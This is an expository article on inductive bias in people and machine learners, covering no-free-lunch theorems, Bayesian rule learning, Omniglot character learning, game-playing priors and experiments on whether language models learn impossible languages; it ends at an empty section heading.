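# Inductive bias and the different solutions that machines and people find to the same problems

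## What inductive bias is and why data alone do not fix the solution

Inductive bias is everything, apart from the data, that makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. The learner may be a person, an animal or a computer program. The term comes from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs work out rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Psychologists and linguists use it too, because a child who learns a word after hearing it two or three times must, like the program, settle on one of many possibilities that fit the examples.

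In the simplest kind of learning from examples, the learner receives training data, which are inputs paired with their correct outputs, such as photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". The learner then produces a rule, called its solution, that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs that were not in the training data. The solution generalizes if it does well on these new inputs.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that no learner can take this step from data alone. He defined a bias, as quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The term is neutral here. A learner without a bias could repeat the answers in its training data but would have no basis for answering new cases.

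*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and is asked for another valid string. Two learners can both understand the example and still answer differently. One might offer "3,4 -> 5", counting along the number line, while the other might offer "3,4 -> 3", which keeps more of the original characters.

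### Eight rules that fit the same five examples

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a slightly larger problem that is still small enough to write out in full. The task is to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether its colour is bright or dull, and whether it smells. These three yes/no properties make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

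Suppose the learner has tried five kinds of bowl. The cold, dull bowls were not tasty, with or without a smell, and neither was the cold, bright, odourless one. The hot, dull bowls were tasty, with or without a smell. Each example halves the number of rules that still fit, from 256 to 128, 64, 32, 16 and then 8. Three kinds of bowl remain untried, and the eight remaining rules correspond to the eight possible ways of labelling those three as tasty or not.

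| Rule for "tasty" | Cold, bright, smelly | Hot, bright, odourless | Hot, bright, smelly | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Hot and dull | no | no | no | 2 |
| Hot, and not both bright and smelly | no | yes | no | 3 |
| Hot, and either dull or smelly | no | no | yes | 3 |
| Hot, or both bright and smelly | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| If bright, then smelly; if dull, then hot | yes | no | yes | 4 |
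| Hot and dull, or else cold, bright and smelly | yes | no | no | 5 |
| Hot, except that bright smelly bowls must be cold | yes | yes | no | 6 |

Every rule in the table fits all five bowls. For each of the three untried bowls, four rules give yes and four give no, so a learner that counted votes would get a tie every time, and studying the five bowls further would not break it.

A preference for simple rules breaks the tie. The last column counts how many times properties appear in the shortest formula for each rule, using only "and", "or" and "not". "Hot" is the simplest rule, with a count of one. Other biases also break the tie. A cautious learner that answers no to any kind of bowl it has not already enjoyed ends up with "hot and dull", and disagrees with a learner that prefers simple rules about two of the three untried bowls.

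Both of these learners rank the rules. A learner can also exclude most rules from consideration. If it considers only rules that use a single property, "hot" is the only one that fits the five examples, so no ranking is needed. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this exclusion a restriction bias and the ranking a preference bias. Restriction is riskier because if the correct rule is "hot and dull", the restricted learner will never find it, however many bowls it tries.

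Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary. Imagine a learner that cannot sense heat but can sense "zot", the property in the bottom row of the table: hot, except that bright smelly bowls must be cold. Zot and hot coincide on all five bowls tried so far. For this learner, "zot" is a rule of length 1 and "hot" is a rule of length 6. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in the 1950s with invented colour words. So the instruction "prefer the simplest rule" is incomplete until we specify the terms in which the learner describes things, and those terms are part of its bias.

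People seem to find rules easier when they are short in ordinary terms. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, showed volunteers drawings of "amoebas" with three or four yes/no features and had them learn which ones belonged to a species. Across 41 kinds of rule, performance fell steadily as the shortest formula for the rule grew longer. Formula length, together with whether the smaller or the larger group served as the positive examples, accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Because the volunteers saw every amoeba before the test, the experiment measured how hard a rule is to learn and retain, which is only indirect evidence of how people fill in cases they have not seen.

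With oatmeal, the learner could taste the other three bowls and would no longer need a bias. But checking every case quickly becomes impractical as the number of properties grows. Ten yes/no properties already make 1,024 cases and about 10³⁰⁸ possible rules, and even a thumbnail photograph consists of thousands of colour values.

### Bayes' rule

Probability theory offers a way to write a bias down exactly. Let *h* stand for a possible rule and *D* for the data. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the rule after seeing the data:

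$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

P(D | h) measures how well the rule fits the data. In the oatmeal example, it is 1 for the eight rules that fit and 0 for the other 248. P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives the rule before seeing any data. The denominator adds up P(D | h)P(h) for every possible rule, so that the resulting probabilities sum to 1. Because those eight rules fit equally well, the data cannot distinguish between them, and any difference in their final probabilities comes from the prior.

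Suppose the prior halves with every extra mention of a property, so that a rule of length 2 gets half the weight of a rule of length 1. After the five bowls, the rule "hot" has a probability of 41%, "hot and dull" 20%, and the longest rule about 1%. The probability that an untried bowl is tasty is the sum of the probabilities of the rules under which it is tasty. This comes to 62% for the hot, bright, odourless bowl, 66% for the hot, bright, smelly one, and 19% for the cold one. A learner with equal priors would put all three at 50%, the same as before it tasted anything.

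### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, in one sense, no inductive bias beats the others whatever the world is like. This result is called the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert scored learners only on cases outside their training data. Loosely speaking, for any two learners, there are as many possible true rules on which the first does better as there are on which the second does. If all possible rules get equal weight, every learner has the same average error, which is one half for yes/no questions.

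The oatmeal table shows this on a small scale. For any set of guesses about the three untried bowls, all the guesses are right under one of the eight surviving rules, one is wrong under three rules, two are wrong under another three, and all are wrong under the last. The average is one and a half errors out of three, whether the guesses came from a preference for short rules, a preference for long ones or a coin toss. Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, a standard practice in which researchers hold back part of the data, test several methods on it and keep the best. Averaged over all possible true rules, keeping the worst method would work just as well.

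Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the theorem's assumption that every labelling of the unseen cases is equally probable. They argue that this amounts to assuming that examples carry no information about other cases, which would make learning impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sequence of one million 1s. Under the theorem's assumption, the next digit is still as likely to be a 0 as a 1.

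Goldblum and colleagues think the theorem matters little in practice because real data look nothing like this. They measure the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of data. Almost all possible strings are incompressible, and at most one in 512 has a program even ten bits shorter than itself. Real data are highly compressible. A standard file-compression program reduced a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but a randomly shuffled version only to 837 megabytes. The probability of drawing anything as compressible as the reviews at random has more than a billion zeros after the decimal point. Goldblum and colleagues also argue that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. For instance, networks designed for photographs performed well on tables of figures, such as those on airline delays, once the figures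 had been encoded in the pixels of an image. If many problems share this structure, one flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can handle many of them.

Wolpert anticipated part of this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where he wrote that the equal weighting is a mathematical tool and that he does not recommend believing in it. A learner's success depends on how well it suits the problems it meets, and knowing only that those problems are not uniformly random is not enough to choose a learner. That is correct, but Goldblum and colleagues also identify the direction in which real data depart from randomness and give evidence that networks are biased in the same direction.

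Their case is still empirical because, as they acknowledge, nobody can prove mathematically what real-world datasets are like. They do use a theorem that guarantees a smaller gap between error on the training data and error on fresh data when the learner's rule has a short description. But the general form of the theorem holds for any prior that the learner fixes in advance, so the guarantee is stronger for rules that are more probable under that prior, whether or not they are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly complain that recent explanations of deep learning use the word "simplicity" in place of a proof.

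Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that a weaker claim still holds, that any learner working from data alone will fail in some situation where another learner succeeds. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that people usually defend a bias by pointing to the occasions on which it worked, but that expecting it to keep working is already generalizing from examples. David Hume described this circularity in the eighteenth century, and it applies to people as much as to machines. The practical question is which biases each has and how well those biases suit the problems they face.

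### Neural networks in plain words

Most of the machine learners in this debate are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical formula made of many simple units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by the weights of the connections, adds the results, and sends on a number that depends on the sum. The weights are the network's main parameters, and modern networks have millions to trillions of them. Changing the parameters changes the rule the network computes.

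Training is the search for parameters that work, usually starting from random values. In a procedure called gradient descent, the training program runs the network on some examples and measures how wrong the outputs are, using a score called the loss. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that would lower the loss, then repeats the process with more examples.

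Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, mostly use a design called the transformer. Earlier designs processed text in order and carried forward a running summary. In a transformer, each position can draw directly on any earlier position, and the network computes how much weight to give each one. Text is split into tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and gradient descent raises the probability of the token that actually did. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that pretraining usually uses trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions or to reason step by step.

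All of this is learning in weights, because it changes the parameters. After training, a model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input while its parameters stay fixed, which is called learning in context.

### Where a network's bias comes from

A big network can fit its training data perfectly in a huge number of ways, just as eight rules fit the five bowls. Four things influence which solution it learns, and each has a rough counterpart in people.

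The architecture is the network's layout, the counterpart of the brain's anatomy in people. It determines which rules the network can express and which it learns easily. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about a shape in one corner carries over to the others. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* that such networks can learn to classify images from fewer examples than plain layered networks.

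The training procedure covers the starting parameters, the size and kind of update steps, and when to stop. The closest equivalent in people is the state of the brain at birth and the way experience changes the connections between nerve cells.

Earlier training data belongs on a list of biases, even though a bias is everything apart from the data, because what counts as data depends on the task. When a pretrained model starts learning a new task, its parameters already reflect its earlier training, which biases what it learns next. A person's earlier experience and schooling bias later learning in the same way.

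Finally, the objective is the quantity that training improves, such as accuracy at predicting the next token. People have drives, rewards and purposes.

These parallels are loose, mainly because evolution helped shape most of the human side. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) compares a network's architecture and much of its starting state to what genes specify, and its training to experience. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) adds that the brain's learning rules and objectives evolved too. In one simulation, described in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks with a simulated evolutionary history learned about ten times faster than networks without one, although the two performed no differently before learning.

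Knowing the sources of a bias is not enough to know the bias itself. *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022) gives the example of two small networks that differ only in depth and learn from the same three data points, yet generalize differently for reasons that are not obvious. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (November 2026) reported that researchers still lack precise terms for comparing the biases of two architectures and match architectures to data largely by trial and error.

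### What "the same solution" can mean

Suppose two learners both call a bowl tasty exactly when it is hot. Their solutions are the same in the sense that they give the same answer for every bowl. But one learner may keep a list of the eight kinds of bowl with a verdict for each, while the other checks only the temperature. If the bowls also vary in a fourth property, such as salt, the list has no entry for the new bowls, but the temperature check still works.

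Two learners that both check the temperature can still differ in their representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode an input. One network may have a single unit that becomes active for hot bowls, while another may encode heat as a pattern across a hundred units, none of which is informative alone.

Cognitive scientists often sort such questions by David Marr's levels of analysis. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate the levels with bird flight. One can ask why flight is possible, which is a question of aerodynamics, or how feathers, muscles and bones produce it. Marr's computational level concerns the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. His algorithmic level covers the system's procedures and representations, and his implementation level covers its physical parts. Two systems that agree at one level may differ at the next. A test also samples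 only some of the possible inputs, so even the claim that two systems give the same answers is usually a guess. For example, all eight rules in the table would get full marks on the five bowls.

### Where the disagreement lies

Everyone in this debate accepts that both people and machines learn with some bias. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics about language models and linguistics, points out that even a very general network cannot represent a rule that no computation could carry out. The disagreement is about where a learner's solutions come from. One view is that people learn as they do because they start life with some structure, such as expectations about objects and other agents, and that machines need something comparable. A second is that a general-purpose learner can acquire that structure from enough of the right data. A third is that solutions depend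 mainly on the learner's limits and goals, so a learner short of time, memory, energy or experience will reach different solutions from one that has plenty, as will a learner with a different goal.

The three views disagree about which solutions a network's design favors. They also disagree about when training data reward the intended rule and when they reward a shortcut, which is a rule that succeeds without using the property the task's designers had in mind. Other disagreements concern whether people and networks that give the same answers share procedures and representations, and how much less data and energy people need than networks, and why.

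## The case for built-in structure

People can often learn a new word, tool or game from a handful of examples. Those who attribute this to built-in structure argue that people's expectations about objects and agents eliminate most candidate rules in advance. On this view, people then look for a compact description, built from parts they already have, of how the examples came about.

The earliest of these expectations concern objects, agents, number and space, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls them core knowledge. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence. By two months of age, and possibly earlier, infants expect objects to hold together, to move along smooth paths, and not to vanish or pass through one another. At about three months, they begin to distinguish characters that hinder others from neutral ones. By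 about six months, they expect a liquid, but not a solid, to pass through a barrier.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues call these abilities "start-up software" and use the Atari game Frostbite to show why they might matter. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A neural network trained from scratch played for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional gamer with about two hours of practice. A later version reached 46% of the professional's score after 231 hours and eventually reached 83%. In informal trials, Ullman and Tenenbaum themselves matched the professional within 20 minutes, after watching two minutes of expert play. People can also switch to a new goal at once, such as getting the lowest possible score or only just beating a friend.

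A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the person brings years of experience to the game and the network brings none. Lake, Ullman and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. They take no position on whether the start-up software is innate. They claim that people already have it when they start a new game, and that it helps them learn the game quickly.

### The number game

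A guessing game shows how people can infer one rule from a few examples. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, asked eight volunteers to imagine a computer program that accepts only some of the numbers up to 100. They saw one or more accepted numbers, supposedly chosen at random, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

Given only 16, the volunteers rated most numbers about equally, with 8 slightly ahead of 9. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, even though "even numbers" fits those four examples just as well.

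In the oatmeal problem, P(D | h) was 1 for every rule that fit, so the data could not separate them. Here the examples are random draws from the numbers the rule accepts, which makes P(D | h) depend on how many numbers that is. If a rule *h* accepts |h| numbers, each draw has a 1/|h| chance of producing any particular one of them. For *n* examples that all fit the rule,

$$P(D \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

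There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the probability of the four examples under that rule is (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. There are fifty even numbers, so the probability under the "even numbers" rule is (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. The four examples are therefore (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as likely under "powers of two". A single example is only about 8 times as likely, which helps explain why the volunteers were so unsure when they had seen only the number 16.

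Size alone would lead to a silly answer, though. The rule "all powers of two, except 32 or 4" accepts only the four numbers already seen, so its likelihood is (6/4)⁴, or about five, times that of "powers of two". It cannot win in Tenenbaum's model because it is not among the 5,083 rules considered, so its prior is zero. Of those rules, 5,050 are runs of consecutive numbers and 33 are mathematical properties such as "prime" or "multiple of ten". The 33 mathematical rules share half of the prior probability, so each gets about 150 times as much as the average run.

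The model then averages over all the rules, as in the oatmeal example. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings. A version that left out the size of the rules accounted for 74%, and one that always used the smallest rule accounted for 47%.

Eight volunteers is a small sample, but an experiment with made-up words gave similar results. After seeing three dalmatians labeled "blickets", people took the word to mean dalmatians, not dogs in general. Both experiments suggest that people choose among a limited set of structured possibilities. They provide little evidence about where these possibilities come from. People presumably learn about powers of two at school, for example.

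### Characters as drawing programs

The volunteers in the number game already had the concept of a power of two, but a learner who sees an unfamiliar letter has to build a new concept. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, collected handwritten copies of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, a data set they named Omniglot. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a short program for drawing it.

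To make up a new character, BPL chooses how many pen strokes to use and how many smaller movements each stroke contains. It takes the movements from a library, with each choice depending on the previous one, and sets their shape and size. It also chooses whether each stroke begins at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along one, or independently. These choices form a program that draws one copy of the character each time it runs. Every run adds a little wobble to the strokes and may stretch or tilt the whole character, so the copies vary as handwriting does.

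If ψ is the program, θ the pen movements on one run and *I* the resulting image, the model is

$$P(\psi, \theta, I) = P(\psi)\,P(\theta \mid \psi)\,P(I \mid \theta)$$

To recognize a character, BPL infers which programs most likely drew an image, then checks how well those programs can redraw a second image. Its prior over characters, P(ψ), is partly built in and partly learned. The researchers specified by hand that characters consist of strokes, movements and attachments. BPL learned the library of movements and the usual number of strokes from 30 practice alphabets, which included recordings of the pen's path.

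In the one-example test, the learner sees a single image of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. Random guessing would give an error rate of 95%. The error rate was 4.5% for people, 3.3% for BPL, 8.0% for a network designed to compare pairs of images, and 13.5% for a standard convolutional network. When the researchers allowed BPL only one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%, so building characters from parts helped.

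Networks soon reached much lower error rates, but often on easier versions of the test. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, point out that many researchers took the 20 characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, and created extra training characters by rotating the originals. One leading design, the prototypical network, had an error rate of 4.0% under those conditions and 13.7% on the original test.

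A later network beat both people and BPL on the original test. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) used the transformer's attention mechanism to match parts of one image with parts of another. Its network had an error rate of 2.5%, and made no errors when it could use the fact that each of the 20 images to be identified showed a different character.

| Learner | Errors after 30 practice alphabets | Errors after 5 practice alphabets |
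|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 22.3–24.0% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same network, with rotated characters added | 1.75% | 4.9% |

The five-alphabet column is the fairer comparison with people, most of whom can read only one or a few alphabets. BPL performs only slightly worse with fewer training alphabets, while the networks perform much worse unless they are also trained on the rotated characters.

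However, built-in structure other than a drawing program can also help. *Learning from One and Only One Shot* (Yu, Mineyev and colleagues, 2022) used no practice alphabets. Its method treats each image as if it were painted on a rubber sheet and measures how much the sheet must be distorted to turn one image into another. The method had an error rate of 6.75% without representing pen strokes. A low error rate on this test is therefore weak evidence that people represent characters as programs.

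BPL's other abilities are better evidence for built-in structure. Given one example of a character, people and BPL each drew new copies, and human judges correctly identified the machine's only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. BPL can also invent new characters in the style of an alphabet. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) describes deep networks as close to optimal at recognizing Omniglot characters, but stresses that the full challenge includes these creative tasks.

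### Taking expectations away from people and giving them to a machine

If prior expectations make people fast, removing the cues those expectations rely on should make people slower. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), using a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They changed how the game looked, and in one version how the ladders worked, but kept the layout and the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

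| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 |
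| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 |

In the hardest version, players moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered games were just visually harder by giving simpler versions to a program that learned by trial and error and had no knowledge of games. It needed millions of actions, but it did no worse when objects lost their meaning or were hidden among decoys. It learned more slowly only when things of the same kind no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network has a built-in bias towards treating similar patterns alike.

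Expectations can also mislead people. In another game, thirty people walked straight to a princess, which ended the game, so they missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

These experiments measure what adults expect, and some of those expectations are learned, such as that keys open doors. But the cues that mattered most were tied to expectations that appear early in infancy. Hiding which things were objects hurt players' performance more than hiding what the objects were for. We would expect this ranking if core knowledge underlies later learning, though it covers only a few cues in a single game.

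In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did the reverse and built such expectations into a machine. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game contains several types of object, that objects affect each other only on contact, and that the game ends when the number of objects of some type reaches zero. Each of its hypotheses is a complete set of rules for a game, and it uses Bayes' rule to find those that best explain what has happened so far. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ hypotheses. EMPA explores by bringing together types of object that it has not yet seen touch, and plans by simulating the results of possible moves.

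The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games in which every object was a colored block. They scored efficiency by how many levels a player won and how few steps it took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds of the 90. A standard deep network was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the games. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, while the network took 250,000 steps to win two and had not won a third after a million.

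EMPA had considerable help. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it did not have to identify them from an image. Its hypotheses were written in a language designed for describing games of this type, and it gave every set of rules in that language the same prior probability. Its advantage in learning the rules therefore came from a restriction bias, since its hypotheses excluded games that worked in other ways. EMPA also needed its planned exploration. It failed at many of the games when the researchers replaced that exploration with mostly random moves.

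### Small domains

Hand-built structure has worked mostly in small domains like these. BPL is built around pen strokes and EMPA around two-dimensional games, and neither could do the other's task. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of such models, explains that focusing on one class of concepts makes the search for a good hypothesis manageable. A universal system would need to handle every class.

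Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *From Priors to Predictions*, ran into this problem with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which the solver must work out from a few examples how to transform a grid of colored tiles. They built into a neural network the assumption that each tile is a separate thing connected to its eight neighbors. Given two to six examples per puzzle, the network solved 9 of 75, all with local rules such as shifting or reflecting a shape. A harder puzzle required recoloring every region of fewer than three tiles. The network could learn this from a few examples too, but only after the researchers replaced the assumption with one that suited the puzzle, treating each connected region as one thing.

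Tsividis and colleagues hope that a richer language for describing the world, combined with better methods for learning programs, will extend their approach to three-dimensional environments and eventually the real world, though they acknowledge that this is an open question. A more convincing reply is that nobody has to write the structure by hand. Lake, Ullman and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that networks might learn it from related tasks. Griffiths and colleagues, including BPL's first author, Brenden Lake, now argue that networks can acquire such biases through meta-learning. They still regard rules and programs as a good description of the problems people solve, but no longer as strong evidence about how the mind solves them.

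### Whether infants learn their expectations

Infants may also learn their early expectations, since a two-month-old has already spent many hours watching things move. Lake, Ullman and colleagues mention a proposal that a simple tendency to notice things that move other things is enough for an infant to start developing the idea of an agent. Researchers have a similar dispute over whether children are born with a grammar, and a genome can specify only a limited amount.

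Defenders of built-in structure can reply that the age at which an expectation appears matters more than its origin, because an expectation present at two months can speed up everything the child learns afterwards. Expectations about objects also seem unlikely to come from learning what particular objects look like, since infants use smooth motion and cohesion to tell objects apart before they use color or texture. And an infant who could learn so much in two months would need a strong bias to do it. Even Griffiths and colleagues, who doubt that the mind runs on symbols, accept that babies are born with powerful biases towards tracking objects and looking for causes.

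With this reply, the claim that structure speeds up learning survives, but the view loses much of what set it apart. If the structure can be learned, the remaining disagreement is over how much of it must be present at birth and whether experience could supply the rest. The game experiments cannot settle this, because the human players were adults and EMPA started with its expectations already in place.

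## The case for learning structure from data

Almost all of the structure that makes people quick learners might come from experience. On this view, people learned their expectations about objects, causes or grammar by solving earlier problems.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the engineering case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while, until systems that relied more on search or learning overtook theirs. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) cite the essay as part of a wider move in machine learning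 towards models that can consider a very broad range of rules.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein made a related argument about brains in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). A network with a great many parameters and a dense sample of the situations it will meet can handle a new case by interpolating between similar cases, without having to discover the simple rule behind the data. They suggested that brains, after long evolution and a lot of experience, work in much this way.

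Neither argument removes the need for inductive bias, since interpolation depends on which cases the learner treats as similar. Sutton's lesson concerns what engineers could build with plenty of data and computing power, but children have far less data. Language is a good test of the view that structure can be learned from data, because many linguists have argued since the 1950s that it could never be learned from data alone.

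### The poverty of the stimulus

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. If a learner has heard only sentences whose subject is right next to the verb, two rules fit everything it has heard. The rule English speakers use makes the verb agree with the subject, which requires treating "the keys to the cabinet" as a unit. The other rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun before it, which requires only word order.

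Noam Chomsky and other linguists generalized cases like this into the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences children hear are compatible with many grammars, yet children in the same community end up with much the same one, so something besides the sentences must favor it. Chomsky further claims that this is Universal Grammar, an inborn system specific to language that limits which grammars a child can consider. It would be a restriction bias, like that of the oatmeal learner that considers only single-property rules. It would also explain why the world's languages resemble one another, because children could not learn languages outside those limits.

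Futrell and Mahowald argue that the bias need not be a restriction or specific to language. They cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained networks with no built-in grammar on English-like text in which subjects and verbs were always adjacent. A rule that verbs agree with the nearest noun fit this text perfectly. But when another noun later came between the subject and verb, the networks still preferred agreement with the subject.

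Not every network has this preference. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald's 2026 answer to their critics, describes some earlier networks that learned a rule based on word order when trained to turn statements into questions. Ahuja and colleagues changed the training objective, and their networks learned the structural rule from the same data. A general learner can therefore learn the right rule from poor data, but whether it does depends on details of its training.

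Networks trained on ordinary text also learn a good deal of grammar. In one set of sentences like the one about the keys, GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one for every plural subject and 79% of singular ones. People chose the right verb 85% of the time on such sentences. Piantadosi goes further than Futrell and Mahowald, treating the success of these models as a refutation of Chomsky's approach.

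Futrell and Mahowald name two biases that might help networks learn language. One favors information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. They trace this bias to the task of predicting the next token. For example, "big brown box" sounds better than "brown big box", and "brown" gives more information about a box than "big" does. The other bias favors rules whose output does not flip with every small change in the input. People also find rules that do flip this way hard, as when working out whether a man who is "not not not not not wearing a tie" is wearing one. Both biases are preferences, so a network can still learn a language that goes against them if the data provide strong enough evidence.

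### Impossible languages

Chomsky and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models' success with English reveals little about how people learn it, because the models learn human languages no more easily than languages people could not learn. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim about ease of learning by rewriting a body of English text according to unnatural rules. They trained small GPT-2 networks from scratch on each version five times, with different random starting parameters each time.

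They compared the networks by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table shows some of their rules applied to one sentence, with each word treated as a token.

| Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes | Perplexity compared with the English control |
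|---|---|---|
| Random order, different for every sentence | messy his He bookshelf very cleans | Highest |
| One scrambled order for each sentence length | very He bookshelf cleans messy his | Second highest |
| Scrambled within groups of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy | Somewhat higher |
| Whole sentence reversed | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | Slightly higher |
| Verb ending moved four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf -s | Barely higher |

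The networks learned the English controls best in every group. For the displaced verb ending, Kallini and colleagues also measured how much probability the networks assigned to the ending at the correct place. This probability was highest when the ending came directly after the verb, but the networks also learned to predict the ending by counting to four.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from these results. Any learner would struggle with the random language, which has no word order to learn, and with the second language in the table, which amounts to a separate scrambled language for every sentence length. The important result, they argue, is that the networks learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, which a learner with Universal Grammar should not do.

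Later experiments have not settled the matter. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. Throughout training, GPT-2 had lower perplexity on each real language than on its scrambled versions, except in Italian, where one mildly scrambled version matched the original. But the networks did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. English scrambled in groups of three was easier for them than ordinary Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

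Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found even less of a preference. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of 54 comparisons across nine languages, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, it did no better on the real language than on a fully reversed version. They acknowledge that their tokenization and training settings differed from those of the earlier experiments, but argue that the results of a sound test should hold despite such changes. However, their count treats negligible and large differences alike, and many of their pairs of learning curves almost coincided.

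Much of this pattern fits a preference for information locality. Reversing a sentence leaves every word beside the same neighbors, so it should make little difference to a learner that relies on nearby words. Scrambling a whole sentence separates words that predict each other, and the networks did worst on sentences scrambled this way. *Language Re-generation* (2026) cites a 2025 result that locality is the main reason some of these languages are harder to learn than others. If so, the networks share a bias with people, but a much weaker and more general one than Universal Grammar.

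Altered word order generally hinders larger models even less. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one altered language, all sentences of the same length were scrambled in the same way. Perplexity on this language was 58% above that of English in GPT-2, 37% above in a three-billion-parameter model and 17% above in the largest. Reversed English was marginally easier than normal English for the three-billion-parameter model. The gap failed to shrink only when words were scrambled at random. However, the large models had already been trained on vast amounts of ordinary text before they saw the altered languages, so the experiment tests how flexible a trained model is and cannot show which languages an untrained model would learn more easily.

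### The objections and the 2026 answer

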